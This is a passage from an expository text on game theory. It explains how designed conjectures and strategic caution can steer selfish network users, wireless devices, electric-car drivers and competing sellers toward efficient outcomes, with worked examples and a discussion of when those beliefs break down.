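x_i = k_i C/[β_i(1 + Σ_j k_j/β_j)]

If every β is 1, the true slope when other users' rates stay fixed, this is the Nash equilibrium. It matches the efficient formula when β_i = 1/ω_i, so the outcome is efficient exactly when

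Σ_i 1/β_i = 1

Two equal users therefore need a β of 2, twice the true slope.

The two users start at the Nash equilibrium, with 4 units of spare capacity. Each expects that using x units will leave 4 − 2(x − 4), or 12 − 2x, units spare. Given this belief, its best choice is to use 3 units, which it expects to leave 6 spare. Spare capacity does rise to 6, because both users cut back to 3 at the same time. If only one had done so, spare capacity would have risen to 5.

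| Believed slopes | Units used | Spare capacity | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 18 and 18 |
| 1.5 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 6 | 24 and 12 |
| 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 8 | 16 and 16 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.8 and 2.4 | 4.8 | 23.0 and 11.5 |

The outcomes in the second and third rows are both efficient, but in the third row one user is worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. The designer's choice of slopes therefore also determines who benefits. In the fourth row, the users are so cautious that they gain nothing.

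Su and van der Schaar prove that the rates converge from any starting point if and only if

Σ_i k_i/[β_i(1 + 2k_i)] < 1

At any efficient point, this sum is less than 1/2, but at the true slope of 1 it can easily exceed 1. For four users with a k of 1 it is 4/3, so if they all respond at once, they overshoot by more each round. With the efficient slope of 4, their rates settle. In a simulation of three users with different exponents, whose data took up different amounts of capacity, the designed slopes raised their utilities from 3.49, 1.56 and 1.25 to 3.80, 2.08 and 2.04, and the rates settled in about eight rounds.

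The believed slope that leads to an efficient outcome need not be a multiple of the true one. Su and van der Schaar (2009), in *Dynamic Conjectures in Random Access Networks Using Bio-inspired Learning*, consider wireless devices that each transmit with some probability in every time slot. A transmission fails if another device transmits in the same slot. A selfish device would always transmit, and if two or more do so, nothing gets through.

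With two devices, it is efficient for each to transmit half the time, so that each gets through in a quarter of the slots. This is an equilibrium if each device believes that raising its own probability by 0.1 lowers the other's chance of being silent by 0.1, although the true effect is zero. Su and van der Schaar prove that such an equilibrium is stable if the devices' probabilities add up to less than 1. Efficient points have a sum of exactly 1, so a designer can choose beliefs that give a stable equilibrium as close to efficient as desired. The network can stay stable with an aggressive device if the others hold back, but too many aggressive devices can make it unstable.

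### A coordinator that hands out conjectures

Morri and colleagues propose a more general method in *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design*. A coordinator chooses a target, such as the outcome with the largest total payoff, and gives each player a conjecture about what every other player will do for each choice the player might make. The conjectures must meet two conditions:

1. If a player makes its target choice, its conjectures correctly predict the other players' target choices.
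2. Under its conjectures, the player's target choice satisfies its first-order condition.

The first condition requires only that the conjectures be fulfilled. Each player then replaces the others' choices with its conjectures, so its expected payoff depends on its own choice alone. The game splits into separate problems that the players can solve at the same time without observing each other. Su and van der Schaar's users, by contrast, have to keep measuring spare capacity.

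With two players who each choose one number, the second condition determines the slope of a player's conjecture:

slope = −(effect of own choice on own payoff)/(effect of other's choice on own payoff)

Both effects are measured at the target. The player then believes that the other's response would cancel whatever it gained from a small change.

In one of their examples, two players take x₁ and x₂ from a common stock K, and player i's payoff is

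ln x_i + ln(K − x₁ − x₂)

At the Nash equilibrium, each player takes K/3, but total payoff is highest when each takes K/4. When both take K/4, taking slightly more raises a player's payoff at a rate of 4/K − 2/K = 2/K, and the other player taking more lowers it at the same rate. These effects cancel if the believed response has slope 1, meaning each player believes the other will always take exactly as much as they do. A player with this belief chooses x to maximize ln x + ln(K − 2x), and so takes K/4.

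This payoff is the logarithm of the link users' utility, with K in place of 12. The two designs also rely on the same belief, that the other player will match each extra unit. A player who believes this expects the stock to fall by two units for every unit it takes.

Morri and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem has a solution under these assumptions:

- Payoffs and conjectures are smooth, and the numbers that define a conjecture, such as its slope and intercept, lie within fixed bounds.
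- Sufficiently extreme choices are bad for the coordinator and for each player.
- At any point, some permitted conjecture has any required value and slope.
- Each player's payoff responds to the others' choices at one point at least.

The first and third assumptions conflict if read literally, because players can choose any number, and lines with bounded slopes and intercepts can't pass through every point. But a coordinator with a particular target needs only conjectures that fit it.

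To ensure that players reach the target, we must also assume that any choice satisfying the first-order condition maximizes the player's expected payoff. Suppose player 1 receives x₁x₂, player 2 receives −x₁x₂, and the target is zero for both. If player 1 believes that player 2 will copy its choice, it expects x₁², so zero is its worst choice even though it satisfies the first-order condition. If player 1 instead believes that player 2 will choose −x₁, it expects −x₁² and chooses zero.

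### Caution instead of a steeper slope

Players may also hold back because they are unsure what the others will do. Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, define an equilibrium in which each player prepares for the worst behaviour within a distance ε of what the others actually do. If ε is zero, this is a Nash equilibrium.

In the link example, an ε of 3 leads to the efficient outcome. Each user prepares for the other to use 6 units instead of 3, and its best response to 6 is 3. Unlike the users with a β of 2, these users have the right slope, but they act on a pessimistic level, as if only 3 units of capacity would be spare when there are 6. For two Cournot firms, Lanzetti and colleagues show that this caution has the same effect as raising marginal cost by ε times the slope of demand.

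Feik, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games*, extend the idea to large groups in which each player ignores its own effect on the total. They apply it to the earlier electric-car example, where the price is fixed in the evening and rises with charging in the later hours. Price takers' total bill in that example is 4/3 of the lowest possible. They find that this ratio, the price of anarchy, falls to 1 when ε is 1.2.

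Their formulas suggest why. If α_k is the slope of the price in hour k and x_k is the driver's charging in that hour, a cautious driver minimizes

expected bill + ε√(Σ_k (α_k x_k)²)

provided that limits on average charging don't bind. The second term is a surcharge on charging in hours when the price could rise. It makes the evening more attractive, because the evening price is fixed. In this example, the formula implies that drivers do a share ε/3 of their charging in the evening. An ε of 1.2 makes the share 40% and brings the bill to within about 1% of the minimum. The exact optimum of 50% requires an ε of 1.5.

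Feik and colleagues describe caution as protection against uncertainty, not as a conjecture. For a given charging plan, though, the surcharge has the same effect on the driver's decision as a conjectured price slope of

β_k = εα_k²/√(Σ_j (α_j x_j)²)

At the optimum, this slope is 0.15 in each later hour, the amount the price would rise if every car charged one more unit. A cautious driver therefore acts as if all the others would copy its changes. The comparison holds only for small changes to the optimal plan. If the driver doubled its charging in every hour, its surcharge per unit would stay the same, whereas a strategic driver with a fixed slope would expect the extra cost per unit to double.

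Caution has to be well calibrated. In the same example, an ε of 3 would push all charging into the evening and return the price of anarchy to 4/3. Another simulation by Feik and colleagues included household demand. In that simulation, drivers with an ε of 4 spread their charging almost evenly and no longer used the overnight dip in demand. Feik and colleagues leave the general conditions under which caution improves coordination to future research.

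### Why players might abandon their beliefs

Designed beliefs are correct at the target but wrong elsewhere, so a player can discover the error by experimenting. Suppose a link user with a β of 2 raises its use from 3 to 3.1. It expects spare capacity to fall to 5.8 and its utility to drop slightly, to 17.98. But spare capacity falls only to 5.9, and the user's utility rises to 18.29.

If one user adopts the true slope of 1 while the other keeps a slope of 2, the first gets a utility of 23.0 and the second gets 11.5. The second user can then raise its utility to 16 by also adopting the true slope, which returns both to the Nash equilibrium. Each user does better with a slope of 1 than with a slope of 2, whatever the other believes.

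Su and van der Schaar's stability result doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that users' slopes never change. It shows only that their rates return to the efficient point after a disturbance. Selection wouldn't preserve the designed slope either. A user with a slope of 2 expects the other to match an extra unit, but the other would actually cut its use by a third of a unit. This conjecture is inconsistent, so it fails Possajennikov's condition for evolutionary stability in an infinite population.

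Cautious drivers have a similar incentive to deviate from the optimum, where electricity costs half as much in the later hours as in the evening. One driver in a large fleet could cut their bill by a third by charging only in the later hours, but if all of them did so, each would pay a third more than at the optimum.

Caution is harder to disprove than a false slope, because a run of quiet nights doesn't rule out a future surge in demand. Feik and colleagues simulated 100 cars facing a two-hour surge at a random time, and found that some caution lowered both average and worst-case costs. But all drivers in each simulated fleet were equally cautious, so the results don't show whether a single driver gains from caution when the others have none.

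Learning doesn't always undo cooperation. *Incomplete information, learning, and natural resource management* (Quérou and Tidball, 2010) studies users of a natural resource who believe that others' consumption responds linearly to their own. No designer chooses these beliefs, and the users update them as they observe the level of the resource. In a large set of situations, the resource settles at a level between those that fully informed users would reach with and without cooperation.

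Designed beliefs are most plausible when the designer also controls the players. Su and van der Schaar intend a network protocol to set the slopes, so the "belief" is a line in a device's software, which the device applies without checking whether it is true. This works only if owners can't profitably reprogram their devices. A toll doesn't have this weakness. If each link user paid the equivalent of 3 units of utility for every unit of capacity it used, it would choose 3 units of capacity even if it knew the true slope. Su and van der Schaar object that users generally have to keep exchanging messages to find the right prices, whereas a protocol sets the slopes once.

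### What the designer needs to know

How much a designer needs to know depends on how much structure the game has. On the shared link, the condition Σ 1/β_i = 1 doesn't involve the exponents k_i or the capacity, so a designer can reach an efficient point without knowing the capacity or how users weigh speed against volume. For example, if capacity doubles from 12 to 24, two users with a β of 2 move from 3 units each to the new optimum of 6 each.

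The designer needs to know the number of users to choose the best slope. If a third user with a β of 2 joins the original link, each user takes 2.4 units and has a utility of 11.5. The highest equal utility is 12, which requires a β of 3. Keeping β at 2 is still much better than using the true slope, which would give each user a utility of 9.

Morri and colleagues allow for much more general payoffs, but their coordinator needs to know how each player's payoff changes with every player's choice. Because players may not trust conjectures from a central authority, they also propose a version in which the coordinator tells each player only the payoff it would receive at the target. The player then looks for a choice and a conjecture under which it expects that payoff and can't expect to do better.

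This version doesn't guarantee that the players reach the target. Suppose the coordinator tells each of the two link users to aim for a utility of 18. A user could choose 4 units, expect the other to use 3.5, and assume a slope of 1.125. It would then expect spare capacity of 4.5 and a utility of 18, and would see no better choice. If both users reason this way, each gets a utility of 16.

The method nevertheless did well in simulations of a coordination game with up to 50 players. When the players were identical, the centralized version gave the best results with up to 15 players, and the alternative version did with 20 or more. When the players differed, the centralized version failed to find any solution in some of the largest games, while the alternative always found one.

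Even the alternative requires the coordinator to know the players' payoffs. Morri and colleagues leave open how a coordinator could manage without knowing them. Such a coordinator could see that the overall result fell short of its goal, but not which players had missed their targets or by how much.

### The same belief among sellers

Whether a designed belief improves the outcome also depends on who the players are. In the sellers' example, a firm's profit is q(90 − Q), which is the link users' utility with 90 in place of 12. The belief that an extra unit uses up two units of capacity corresponds to the belief that selling an extra unit lowers the price by 2, or r = 1. This belief moves two firms from the Cournot outcome to the cartel one. Their profits rise by an eighth, just as the link users' utilities do, but buyers lose more than the firms gain.

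Caution has the same effect. If each firm prepares for its rival to produce 22.5 units more than the rival really does, both produce the cartel output. Lanzetti and colleagues simulated four firms competing in three markets and found that caution led the firms to produce less and raised every firm's payoff. They call this "coordination via robustification", but they count only the firms' payoffs, and buyers pay higher prices when output falls.

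Morri and colleagues also apply their method to Olsder's example, aiming to maximize the two players' combined payoff. If the players are sellers who set prices, the designed conjectures lead them to charge more than twice their Nash prices. A designer who also counted buyers' surplus would instead want the sellers in the original example to believe that an extra unit does not affect the price.
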